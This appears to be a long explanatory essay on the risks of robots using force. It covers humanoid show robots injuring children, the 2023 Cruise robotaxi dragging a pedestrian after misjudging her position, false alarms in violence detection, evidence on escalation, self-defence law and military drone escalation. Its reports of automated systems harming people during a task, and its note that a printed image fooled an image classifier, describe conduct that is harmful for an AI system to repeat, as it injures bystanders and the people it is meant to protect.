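The best-known recent injuries caused by humanoid robots happened at shows, where none of the robots was trying to protect anyone. But most of these injuries illustrate how a movement can go as planned and still hurt someone standing in the wrong place.

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot was performing martial arts at an amusement park in the botanical garden of Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, when its spinning kick hit a boy in the stomach. He doubled up in pain. The park had no solid barrier and many children were watching from close by, according to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026) in the Chinese news weekly 中国新闻周刊. A parent later said that the boy was all right. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* (2026) lists the robot as probably a Unitree G1 and the exact cause of the kick as not established.

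Accounts differ on who or what was controlling the robot. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, in *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026), cites Chinese reports that the park's manager was operating it. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, says that shows of this kind use programmed moves, which suggests a set routine. Both could be true if the operator presses a button to start a programmed kick. The operator then has to notice a child stepping forward before pressing the button, because there may be no time to stop the leg afterwards.

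Lim also puts the force of a G1 kick at about 100 newtons but does not name anyone who measured it, and a single unsourced figure for a fast metal foot deserves little trust. If the figure is right, the kick was within the specification's limit for an adult's abdomen, which is 110 newtons even for sustained pressure. The kick would then show why limits based on adults do not establish what is safe for a child.

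Earlier that year, on 21 March, a dancing robot in Shaanxi province swung its arm into a boy's face. NDTV reports that this robot was also believed to be a G1. This show did have a cordon, but the boy was standing within reach of the robot's arms. Handlers pulled the robot away, and it carried on with its programmed routine in the middle of the ring, so the collision evidently did not trigger a stop.

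The worst injury in these reports predates both of those cases but became widely known only in August 2026. On 12 November 2025, a robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a kindergarten trip to a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. Her mother said doctors expected the girl to need about three years of laser treatment, followed by surgery on the scar, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026).

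In this case, nobody disputes that a member of staff was operating the robot by remote control. The museum said that he had misjudged the safe distance. Unitree made the robot, but the reports don't name the model. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026) that staff were still testing the show, which had not officially opened. The family has since settled with the companies and institutions involved.

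A case in Chengdu in February 2026 was different because the robot did not move as planned. The humanoid, about 1.6 metres tall, left its set path, moved towards the crowd and knocked over an elderly person in the front row, who was diagnosed with soft-tissue bruising. 中国新闻周刊 doesn't name the manufacturer. The injury was mild, but an old person who falls backwards onto a hard floor can easily be hurt much more seriously.

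In the summer of 2026, before news of the girl in Xiangyang spread, humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of nobody seriously hurt or killed by one of these robots. There are no reliable figures for the number of shows, so an injury rate can't be calculated from these cases. Minor injuries also probably often go unreported.

Keeping people at a distance would have prevented most of these injuries. The operations manager of one Chinese amusement park told 中国新闻周刊 that his staff clear people away before any large movement and that every show has a safety officer as well as an operator. A robot meant to catch, block or hold someone has to get close to that person, so it can't rely on distance for safety.

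## What happens when the robot misreads the situation?

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a woman, stopped, and then drove forward with her underneath. The software had wrongly located her at the side of the car, and it moved the car forward as a safety measure to get it out of traffic.

### The crash, second by second

The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody inside. Most of the public evidence comes from an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) released along with a law firm's report on Cruise's dealings with regulators. Cruise paid for both and blacked out much of the technical detail. Stanford CIS (2024), a research centre at Stanford's law school, points out that Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, a more critical account, Carnegie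 Mellon safety engineer Koopman (2024) combined the timelines in the two documents and looked for safety lessons that neither document was meant to provide.

The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both set off across the junction. A woman stepped onto the crossing on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below count from when the robotaxi hit her.

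| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed (miles an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her without braking | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 |
| 0 | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her | 18.6 |
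| +0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| +1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | up to 7.7 |
| +5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger another stop | slowing |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet (6 metres) further on | 0 |

The software tracked the woman and the Nissan accurately until they collided. Almost two seconds before the collision, the paths it predicted for them were already consistent with a crash. But it checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path, and did not account for what would happen if they hit each other. After the Nissan struck her, the software tracked her only intermittently. It finally braked because something it could not identify was in the road ahead.

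Cruise said afterwards that its car had "unavoidably" struck her. Exponent calculated that the car could have stopped in time only if it had started braking the moment she landed in its lane. Attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, so a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman points out that the robotaxi had sped up by 8 miles an hour while she was walking across its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. He thinks speeding up may have broken a California rule on approaching people in crossings. A slower car would have had more time to stop, and at least some drivers would have braked on seeing the Nissan hit her.

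As for the dragging, Exponent agrees that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without finding out what it was.

### Why the car pulled over

The robotaxi was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for a stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle enters to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't continue its journey. Despite the name, Koopman explains, the risk in that state doesn't have to be the lowest available. Cruise's cars tried to reach this state by stopping away from moving traffic.

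A car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash or hold up an ambulance. San Francisco's emergency services had already complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads and getting in their way. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that this criticism may explain why the car was programmed to move so soon, although that reason doesn't appear in the published analysis.

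According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the cars pulled over after some collisions but not others, depending on what a car hit, which part of it made contact and how severe the impact seemed. In this collision, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the software recorded a side impact, so the car headed for the outermost lane instead.

The software made that mistake because it located the impact using tracking data from just before the collision. By then the woman was so close to the bumper that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. They could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. Without consistent data on her position, the software placed her at the side.

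The robotaxi's digital map also contained an error. The car was already in the outermost lane, so the software should have treated it as having arrived. But the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software rejected the spot. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was despite the mistake about the side impact.

The software pulled over, dragging the woman, because it had her position wrong. Identifying her as a person would not have prevented this, because after a collision the software already treated anything that wasn't a vehicle or another large object as a possible person.

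It also failed to use several clues that she was still there:

- It had lost track of a pedestrian who had just been hit a few feet away, and it did not assume that she must still be nearby.
- Its front wheel had run over something hard enough to trigger the anti-lock brakes.
- Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never identified or tracked them.
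- A front wheel spun during the pull-over because she was physically resisting the car's movement.

The car eventually stopped for the wrong reason. Its software detected one wheel turning at a different rate from the others and responded as if the car's ability to drive was impaired. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Exponent found no failed sensor, computer hardware fault or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The weakness was in the design, which let the car move based on a single guess about where she was.

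### What would have prevented the dragging

The simplest alternative was for the car to wait for help. Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but the car had stood still for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote assistance is justified after a collision, even if the car blocks a lane. He also thinks a safety driver would probably have stopped the car and prevented the dragging.

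He also suggests changes to the software. It could keep allowing for a pedestrian it has lost track of, and engineers could train it on pictures of legs sticking out from under a car. It could also slow down when a crash is about to happen in the next lane. This last change seems especially useful because it would have helped before the robotaxi hit her, and it doesn't require the software to predict where anyone will end up.

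Remote confirmation also has weaknesses. A staff member in Arizona described seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Yet Cruise first classed the crash as minor, partly because the remote centre had described it that way, and took about two hours to change the rating. The first two video clips the car sent automatically did not show the dragging. Someone approving the car's next move needs to see what is under the car now, which a recording of the original impact may not show.

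Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023 and said the updated version would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The recall covered a narrow problem that could arise after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise had spent about three weeks running simulations and searching old driving data to work out when it might happen again. The update may well have fixed that problem, but the software could misread another unusual crash in a different way.

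The woman survived with severe injuries, and Koopman cites reports of a settlement of $8 million to $12 million. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October 2023, partly because state regulators said the company hadn't told them about the dragging. The chief executive left, and the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce. Fortune (2024) reported that federal prosecutors were investigating by January 2024. General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

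Robotaxis still sometimes pull over after hitting someone. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to Waymo, the child got up and walked to the pavement, and the car stopped, moved to the side of the road and waited there until the police let it go. One case can't establish how robotaxis behave in general. Pulling over is far less dangerous when the injured person is known to be clear of the wheels, but a person thrown under a car is much harder to locate than one standing on the pavement.

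### Threats that are only apparent

A robot that uses force to stop violence has to work out whether anyone is attacking and who is attacking whom, as well as where people are.

*Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (Colledanchise, 2021) uses the term "apparent threat" for innocent behaviour that looks dangerous. In one of its imagined scenarios, people are playing airsoft, a game with replica guns that fire plastic pellets, in an abandoned building. A passer-by reports them to the police for trespassing, and an officer sends in a drone to look around. The drone detects a woman shooting at a man with a rifle and fires a Taser at her.

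The drone's observations are mostly correct. The woman did aim at the man and pull the trigger. The drone is missing the facts that the rifle fires plastic pellets and that the man agreed to the game, and a closer view of the woman might not reveal either one.

People make the same mistake. Colledanchise mentions a disabled man in Sweden whom three police officers shot dead while he was carrying a toy gun. In another case, an American officer who thought an autistic man was holding his therapist hostage fired at the man and hit the therapist. These cases don't show how often a robot would make this error, but they do show that trained officers can make it even with a direct view of the scene.

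Play fighting is difficult for a similar reason. Two teenagers wrestling on the grass may make the same movements as two who are trying to hurt each other. Laughter, pauses and taking turns can help distinguish play from a real fight, but a robot that analysed only a second or two of video might miss all of these. A play fight can also turn into a real one without any obvious change in the movements.

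A rescuer can look like an attacker to a robot that arrives late. Suppose a man punches a stranger, and a bystander pins the attacker to the ground. A robot arriving at that point detects only one person pinning another. If it pulls the bystander off, it frees the attacker. The robot would need information about the previous half-minute, which might be available only from a security camera or a witness.

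Someone could also fake an assault to make a robot hurt a particular person. For example, an accomplice might scream and fall down as the target walked past. To demonstrate how easily a false object can fool a machine, Colledanchise showed a printed picture of a fire extinguisher to Google's image-recognition service, which identified it as a fire extinguisher with 94 per cent confidence. This doesn't prove that a staged assault would fool a robot. His wider point is that tricking a robot this way doesn't require hacking, because its hardware and software keep working normally.

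The tests of danger recognition by Jindal and colleagues offer limited help here, because predicting an injury is a different task from judging whether someone means to cause one. A model could correctly predict that a tackle will hurt someone and still fail to distinguish an assault from a rescue or a rugby match.

A walking robot can't safely switch its motors off whenever it is unsure, and Colledanchise gives two other examples, a car on a motorway and a drone above a crowd. Colledanchise also notes that many ways of recovering from a mistake assume that the robot can reverse what it has done. That assumption holds when a robot has blocked someone and can back away, but not when it has given someone an electric shock.

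### How many alarms would be real?

Even a very accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms, because violence is rare. Suppose that 1 in every 10,000 encounters a robot observes is violent, and that its detector is right 99 per cent of the time, both when there is violence and when there isn't. These figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and nobody has shown that a robot can reach 99 per cent accuracy in a real street.

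In a million encounters, 100 would be violent, and the detector would flag 99 of them. It would also flag 1 per cent of the 999,900 peaceful encounters, which is 9,999. So only 99 of the 10,098 alarms would be real, or about 1 in 100.

The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = (v × d) / (v × d + (1 − v) × f)

Here *v* is the share of encounters that are violent, *d* is the share of violent encounters that the detector flags, and *f* is the share of peaceful encounters that it flags. The table gives the result for three levels of accuracy, assuming the detector is equally accurate for violent and peaceful encounters.

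| Violent encounters | 99% accurate | 99.9% accurate | 99.99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |

If a robot's violence detector raises false alarms as often as violence occurs, about half of its alarms are false. When violence occurs in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, a detector that raises more than one false alarm per 10,000 encounters will be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm.

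Reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are real much more than catching every attack does. If the detector in the first example caught all 100 attacks instead of 99, the share would still be about 1 per cent. If it instead flagged only 0.1 per cent of peaceful encounters by mistake, the share would rise to 9 per cent. An engineer can usually reduce false alarms by making the detector demand stronger evidence, but it will then miss more attacks. A detector that wrongly flagged only 1 peaceful encounter in 10,000 might catch just 80 of the 100 attacks, leaving 20 victims without its help. It would raise about 180 alarms, of which 44 per cent would be real.

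In a shopping centre with 2,000 encounters a day, a patrol robot using the first detector would raise about 20 false alarms a day and detect a real attack about once every five days. If the robot used force in response to every alarm, it would intervene in 101 peaceful encounters for every violent one. That could reduce harm overall only if stopping one attack prevented more harm than 101 mistaken interventions caused, including any fights that started when people resisted. A spoken warning would be much easier to justify on the same evidence, because a mistaken warning does little damage.

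A robot that goes only where someone has reported violence, like the school drones in Florida, would be right in more of its alarms, because a larger share of the encounters it observes would be violent. If 1 report in 10 is correct, even the 99 per cent detector would be right in 92 per cent of its alarms. However, this assumes that whatever misled the caller doesn't also mislead the detector. If a caller mistakes an airsoft player for a gunman, the detector is likely to make the same mistake.

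The same problem limits the value of checking twice. A replica rifle has the same shape in every frame of video, so the robot could easily make the same mistake three times. A second alarm from the 99 per cent detector would raise the chance of real violence from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent, and a third to 99 per cent, only if the errors were independent. The robot would probably learn more by asking the players what they were doing.

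## How can a robot's force make a confrontation between people worse?

A robot that correctly detects a fight can still make it worse, because the people fighting respond to what the robot does. Some criminologists describe violence as a chain of such responses, in which each person's next move depends more on what the opponent just did than on their own earlier behaviour. A robot that steps in joins this chain. Most evidence about how people respond comes from encounters between humans, and the little that exists on robots mainly involves robots that used no force.

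### Holding someone back

On a June evening in 2017, a surveillance camera in Amsterdam recorded a fight between a customer and a security guard who had refused to let him into a shop after closing time. *Intervention in (inter)action* (Ejbye-Ernst, 2022) describes how other people tried to stop it. Two shoppers dragged the customer across the pavement while a shop employee tried to hold the guard. The guard broke free and kicked the customer, who was still on the ground. Bystanders then stood between the two men, but the customer broke away from the person holding him and headed for the guard again. A man who had started by holding up his palms now pulled the guard backwards with his full weight.

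If a robot seizes only one of two fighters, he can't protect himself from the other. The robot also has to interpret his struggling, which may mean that he wants to attack, escape or breathe. If its software tightens the grip whenever he struggles, the pain may make him struggle harder, and the grip will tighten again. This escalation is plausible, but the evidence that people resist a hold comes from humans restraining humans.

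Physical intervention usually helped in the Amsterdam footage. Ejbye-Ernst analysed 52 street conflicts involving 122 antagonists, the people arguing or fighting. He divided each recording into three-second segments. When an antagonist was aggressive in one segment, he checked whether the aggression continued in the next, and whether someone had just intervened. He compared each antagonist's behaviour at different moments, so differences in temperament between people could not explain the result.

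An intervention roughly halved the odds that the aggression would continue. Halving the odds is less than halving the chance. If someone had a 40 per cent chance of carrying on, an intervention would cut it to about 25 per cent. The effect depended on what the third party did:

| Type of intervention | By whom | Odds of continuing, relative to no intervention | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
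| Physical force | Someone with a social tie to the antagonist | 0.46 | 0.29 to 0.72 |
| Physical force | Stranger | 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| Disapproval | Someone with a social tie to the antagonist | 0.82 | 0.39 to 1.71 |
| Disapproval | Stranger | 1.72 | 0.85 to 3.48 |

Physical force here means pushing, holding back, hauling away or blocking. Disapproval includes raised palms, pointing and light touches. The estimates for disapproval come from only 70 observations, and their intervals are wide enough that it could either help or do harm. The recordings had no sound, so robot designers can't use them to judge whether spoken warnings work.

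The benefit of force may also be brief. An antagonist who went quiet in someone's grip for three seconds and then broke free would count as having stopped. A robot would usually be a stranger to the people involved, and the result for strangers was no longer statistically significant when Ejbye-Ernst used segments of one or two seconds.

By contrast, *Third Parties Mirror the Aggression of the Antagonists* (Ejbye-Ernst, Lindegaard and Bernasco, 2021) cites three earlier studies in which aggressive interventions tended to make conflicts more violent. These results are compatible with the 52-conflict analysis because it counted only non-violent acts as interventions, so it included a bystander who pulled a man away but not one who punched him. Some of the earlier studies also compared whole incidents by how severe they became. Severe fights attract rougher interventions, so it is hard to tell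 whether the interventions made the fights worse.

The footage suggests that a firm hold often calms a fight and that a blow may inflame it. A robot that blocks someone or pulls them away is more like a hold, and a drone that rams someone is more like a blow, but nobody in the footage was dealing with a machine.

### When bystanders join in

A robot that breaks up a fight in public will often find other people already trying to. Bystanders intervene in nine out of ten public fights, according to Lancaster University's *Bystanders will intervene to help victims of aggressive public disputes*, which describes what was then the largest study of conflicts caught on surveillance cameras. Most of them try to calm things down. Lancaster University also describes a separate analysis of 42 incidents among drinkers in a city centre, where violence was most likely to be prevented when several people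 stepped in and supported one another. Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019) reports that just over one in ten people who tried to calm a public assault became a target themselves, and that strangers met aggression less often than people who knew a victim.

A robot could do harm just by arriving, if bystanders step back and leave it to act alone. Bystanders might also attack the robot. In 46 Amsterdam conflicts with 565 interventions, Ejbye-Ernst and his colleagues found that bystanders became rougher as the person they were trying to stop became more violent. They suggest that bystanders may need more force to make a violent person respond, may want to punish him or may become angry because he is. If a robot is hurting someone's friend, the same reasons could lead that friend to use more force on the robot as its grip tightens.

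Roles also change during a fight. Ejbye-Ernst and colleagues mention an older study in which the active third parties had started out as main antagonists in 48 per cent of the cases that involved any. A robot that labels someone a fighter may grab him just as he starts trying to separate the others.

Some studies have looked at how bystanders treat robots, but the robots in them were either being mistreated or only collecting rubbish. In a laboratory experiment at Yale, participants sometimes stepped in when another person mistreated a robot, especially if other robots expressed sadness, according to Yale Daily News. IEEE Spectrum, however, calls human bystanders unreliable at stopping such attacks. We can't tell from either account whom a crowd would help if a robot were pinning a person to the ground.

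The crowd's opinion of whoever sent the robot may matter too. Bu, Fischer and Ju (2025), in *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, studied 274 encounters with two remotely driven rubbish bins in a New York plaza and interviewed 65 people or groups. People reacted to the robots' behaviour, but also to the idea of deploying them and to what their deployment might mean for society. People will probably react to a police robot in the same way, and a crowd that distrusts the police may be quicker to pull someone free of it.

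None of this research is easy to apply to violence at home. *Bystander Intervention in Intimate Partner Violence* (Kuskoff and Parsell, 2023) found only 13 suitable studies of what happens when bystanders intervene, and the immediate response depended heavily on the context.

### When someone takes the robot for an attacker

In the United States, the woman at the hole would probably be within her rights to kick the approaching robot, even though it was trying to save her.

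Self-defence in American law has two main conditions, according to *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023). A person must reasonably believe, even if mistakenly, that physical harm is imminent, and the response must be proportional to the threat. Harm is imminent if it is happening or about to happen, so the woman could kick the robot as it came at her, but she could not chase and smash it after it had backed away.

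The requirement that self-defense be proportionate to the threat protects a robot much less than a person. Someone who gets punched generally isn't justified in responding with lethal force. But a robot is property and has no right to preserve itself, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that a person may be justified in destroying it even when the threat is fairly minor.

An ordinary, well-behaved robot could also frighten someone. In one imagined case, a robot quietly follows a woman home at night, keeping what its software treats as a polite distance, and then speeds up to pass her. In another, a legged robot bumps into somebody at a blind corner and sits down as a safety measure, but this strange movement makes the person feel less safe.

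A robot may not calm people by retreating. The second case, an American court case described by Zhu and colleagues, involved a man who kicked another and then stepped back. When the other man attacked him with a knife, the man who had stepped back had regained his right to self-defence, because people generally understand stepping back as leaving a fight. Robots have no equally familiar way to signal this. Even people with experience of robots may be alarmed by them. Lindsay Ouellette had used delivery robots in experiments for her doctorate, yet she told Billy Penn (2026) that she was caught off guard when one rolled in front of her in Philadelphia.

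Zhu and colleagues, engineers and computer scientists, argue that self-defence should be easier to justify against a robot than against a person because robots are unfamiliar. Courts may not agree, and the law varies between states. Their argument also relies on imagined scenarios and on cases between humans. They leave robots that protect people for later work, so it is unclear whether someone could lawfully hit a robot that police had sent to restrain them.

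### Attacks on robots that used no force

People also attack robots that pose no threat. In 2026, Americans kicked, tipped over and beat food delivery robots in several cities, according to the New York Times report *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (The Business Times, 2026). A man in Miami tried to throw one off a bridge. Three men in Sacramento filmed themselves slamming one onto the pavement, and the video drew nearly 2.5 million views.

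About 5,000 of these robots work in the United States, mostly without incident. The available incident rates come from individual operators and may use different definitions of an incident. Lautier, in *Les robots de livraison se font tabasser en pleine rue*, reports 1,600 acts of vandalism in 80,000 deliveries by Kiwibot robots in Berkeley, or one for every 50 deliveries. The head of Serve Robotics puts incidents at under 1 per cent of 100,000 trips, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Roboti rozvážejí jídlo, lidé je kopou. Amerika zkouší, zda spolu dokážou žít*. Police figures are of little use because companies rarely report attacks.

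People's motives for attacking robots include anger about lost jobs, irritation at blocked pavements and the hope of attention online. In Ouellette's experiments, possible gain mattered more than a wish to punish the robot, and human-like features did not make people more willing to spare it. She also asked college students whether they would kick a delivery robot for $100, and one in five said they would consider aggression. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people would do in the street, but some people have attacked robots without being paid.

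People who vandalize a delivery robot can't claim self-defence, and police in Philadelphia told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that they could face a charge of criminal mischief. But a frightened person and a vandal may kick a robot in the same way. If a robot that can use force treats every kick as the start of an assault, it may injure someone who would only have dented a panel.

The delivery company Starship Technologies has chosen a milder response. It says its robots try to go round anyone who blocks them or politely ask the person to move, according to Interesting Engineering's *Food delivery robots are being robbed in the US*. If the situation gets worse or someone tampers with a robot, the robot can sound a siren.

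### When the person can see a weapon

The best evidence that carrying a weapon can increase the use of force comes from human police in the City of London, the capital's financial district. Between June 2016 and June 2017, criminologists from the University of Cambridge led a trial that randomly assigned an officer with a Taser stun gun to 400 shifts and compared these with 400 shifts without one, covering 5,981 incidents in total. The university reports that officers carrying Tasers used force 48 per cent more often than officers on the shifts without them, and that unarmed officers working alongside the carriers used force 19 per cent more often.

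Officers drew a Taser only nine times and fired it twice, so the increase in force consisted mostly of other kinds, which can range from handcuffing to irritant spray. Six assaults on officers took place on Taser shifts and three on the others. Ariel, Lawes and colleagues (2019) also report in *The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”* that force rose by 23 per cent across all officers, while complaints fell from nine to five.

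The researchers attribute the increase to the "weapons effect", in which the sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive. The psychologist Leonard Berkowitz first demonstrated it in 1967, in a laboratory experiment with a rifle in the room. They think suspects became more hostile when they saw the Taser, and officers responded with more force. Neither injuries to suspects nor complaints rose, which suggests to them that the police weren't starting the trouble. But the officers knew when they were carrying a Taser, which may have made them bolder, and the trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

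In *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*, Ché Donald, vice-chair of the Police Federation of England and Wales, which represents officers, disputes the findings because the numbers are tiny and the police force studied is unusual. He is right about the assaults, because if nine assaults were equally likely to fall on either kind of shift, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three about half the time. His objection is much weaker against the rise in the use of force, which was statistically significant. That result still might not hold in a larger or more typical police force.

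Donald also argues that officers with Tasers go to more dangerous calls. That could explain part of the 48 per cent, because the trial randomized shifts, not individual calls. It doesn't easily explain the 23 per cent rise across all officers, because sending Taser carriers to the worst calls would leave the easier ones to their colleagues, and the total should stay about the same. It could still explain some of that rise if having a Taser available led the police to take on riskier work overall.

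He also argues that officers nationally resolve 85 per cent of incidents involving a Taser by aiming the weapon's red dot at the person, without firing. He cites no source for the figure, though the London trial is roughly consistent with it, since officers fired only two of the nine times they drew a Taser. But some of the incidents that ended without a shot might have ended peacefully without a Taser too. The 85 per cent also covers only incidents involving a Taser, while the trial measured the effect of carrying one through every encounter on a shift. Aiming a Taser could therefore end many confrontations even if wearing one makes other encounters rougher.

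If suspects in the trial were reacting to the sight of the weapon, a robot with a visible stun gun could provoke them in the same way. If the officers became bolder, the effect might carry over to a teleoperated robot, whose operator could also feel bolder, but not to an autonomous one. Ariel and colleagues suggest hiding the Taser, but the trial did not test this. A hidden weapon would be less likely to provoke people, but it also couldn't deter anyone who didn't know about it.

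### When the operator is somewhere else

Some experiments indirectly support the worry that operators use force more readily from a distance. An essay on the politics blog Duck of Minerva, written after the Dallas killing, cites studies of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which killing one person saves five from a runaway trolley. Approval of the killing was 31 per cent when people imagined pushing the victim off a footbridge, 59 per cent when they imagined using a switch instead, and 63 per cent when the switch was also far from the bridge.

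Almost all of this increase came from replacing the push with a switch, and distance added only four percentage points. This suggests that people are held back more by having to use their own hands than by being nearby. A joystick also removes physical contact, so the concern about operators still applies, though more because of the lack of contact than the distance. But the experiments didn't involve robots or police, and nobody answering the questions was in danger.

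A reader replied to the essay with the opposite argument, that an officer in the room may shoot because she fears she is about to be shot, while an operator elsewhere has no such fear. This is also plausible. The drone attacks in Haiti show that an operator's safety and a clear video picture don't guarantee restraint, but they don't show how the same people would have behaved on the ground. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare similar incidents that officers handled in person and through a robot.

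With an autonomous robot, someone has to decide before the confrontation, not during it, how readily the robot uses force. That person works even further from the scene than a drone pilot.

### A robot can afford to wait

The strongest reason to expect robots to calm confrontations is that they have no lives to defend. A police officer who meets a man with a knife may have to shoot him to survive. A robot in her place could back away, or let him stab it. A Kiwibot delivery robot costs about $2,500, and even a far more expensive machine is worth less than a life. The robot could also wait in a doorway for hours, repeating an offer to talk.

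This would interrupt several of the routes to escalation. If the robot never tries to hold a person, they have no hold to struggle against, and if someone hits the robot in panic, it doesn't hit back. If Ariel and colleagues are right that suspects become more aggressive and officers then respond with more force, a robot could avoid responding that way.

Experience with human police supports part of this argument, because officers have used less force without getting hurt more often. Avon and Somerset Police, in south-west England, replaced repetitive drills in physical techniques with two days of role play. Officers practised scenes such as a street fight or a domestic incident, facing anything from compliance to serious violence, and trainers could pause and replay a scene. Sanders, Bancroft and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Training on Use of Force by Police*, followed 1,843 officers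 for 100 weeks. They took the course at different points in a year, as their refresher training fell due, so officers still waiting served as a comparison group.

In a typical week, 11.2 per cent of the comparison group used force. Training reduced that share by 8.0 to 10.9 per cent, to roughly 10 per cent of officers. The weekly chance that an officer's use of force injured a member of the public fell by about a third, and injuries to officers did not rise. Arrests went up slightly, which suggests that officers weren't using less force simply because they were doing less police work.

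The trial covered one police agency, assignment wasn't fully random, and the data came from forms officers filled in about their own conduct. Still, it is good evidence that some of the force police use is avoidable. It does not show that a robot could avoid using that force, because the officers learned to judge people and talk to them as well as to hold back.

Waiting also works best when only the robot is in danger. If a man is beating someone, a robot that waits leaves the victim to be hit again. In the Amsterdam footage, physical force was the only kind of intervention with a measurable calming effect. People who learn that a robot always gives way may take advantage of it, particularly if Ouellette is right that many attackers hope to gain something. A heavy two-legged robot can't safely take every blow either, because it may fall on the person who hit it.

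Police standoffs involving robots give this argument mixed support. The San Jose case fits it best, because police used a robot to deliver pizza to a man and no officer had to come within his reach. But police in Ohio used their robot to deploy tear gas, and police in Dallas used theirs to kill, although the robot could not be injured or killed and could have stayed where it was. The reader who replied to the Duck of Minerva essay points out that a robot able to carry a bomb can usually carry tear gas or a stun grenade instead. Nobody knows whether those would have worked in Dallas.

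In Dallas and Ohio, police used force through the robot only after hours of standoff, so neither case shows what happens when police send a robot first. People operated all three robots remotely, and these incidents became known partly because they were unusual. They show that a robot gives police more time and options, but people still decide how to use them.

A field trial could compare similar incidents with and without a robot, much as the London trial compared shifts with and without a Taser. Nobody seems to have published such a trial of a robot that uses force on people. The demonstrations of school drones can't replace one, because nobody in them was really trying to fight back.

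## Can force used by military robots widen a conflict?

When a military robot sinks a ship, a government can respond in a different place and with a much bigger weapon. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side deliberately takes an action that it considers limited, but the action crosses a line that matters to the other side and provokes a reaction the first side didn't intend. A missile launched by mistake is a different case, because the launch itself is unintended.

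Lin-Greenberg explains in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) that a crisis can intensify, spread to a wider area, or both. A state's response depends largely on which line it thinks its opponent has crossed. The opponent may not know where that line is, and may not agree that destroying an uncrewed aircraft counts as an attack.

### Why machines might make this more likely

A machine can react faster than its commanders can intervene. Some armoured vehicles carry systems that automatically try to intercept incoming anti-tank rockets, because a crew would be too slow to approve each shot. In a 2020 article for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, Fukuda considers such defensive systems less worrying than offensive ones, although an air defence system could still mistake an airliner for a threat. An offensive weapon with the same reaction time could fire several times before a commander learned of the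 first shot. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, some analysts fear "flash wars" for this reason.

Two opposing machines can also follow rules that seem safe separately but are dangerous together. Suppose two countries send armed drones to patrol the same stretch of sea. One drone approaches any unidentified craft and fires if that craft aims a weapon at it. The other aims its weapon at anything that approaches. When they meet, the first drone approaches, the second aims, and the first fires. If each step takes half a second, this all happens in a second and a half, without either government deciding to attack. Neither could have found the problem in testing, because each keeps its software secret from the other.

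Shared traffic rules might keep such machines apart, but a scholar at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, argues that the current rules for air and sea are ambiguous or don't apply to uncrewed craft. Breaking Defense reports that experts in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for these craft even if China rejected the rules, or agreed to them and then broke them.

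A government whose forces are attacked by a robot may doubt whether anyone ordered the attack. If a drone fires on a patrol boat, the boat's government has to decide whether the cause was an order, a software error or an operator who exceeded his instructions. The government that sent the drone can claim a malfunction even if it ordered the attack, and it may struggle to prove a real one. Sometimes it isn't clear whose machine it was. The Atlantic Council, describing a wargame about uncrewed undersea vehicles, calls them "less attributable" than crewed submarines.

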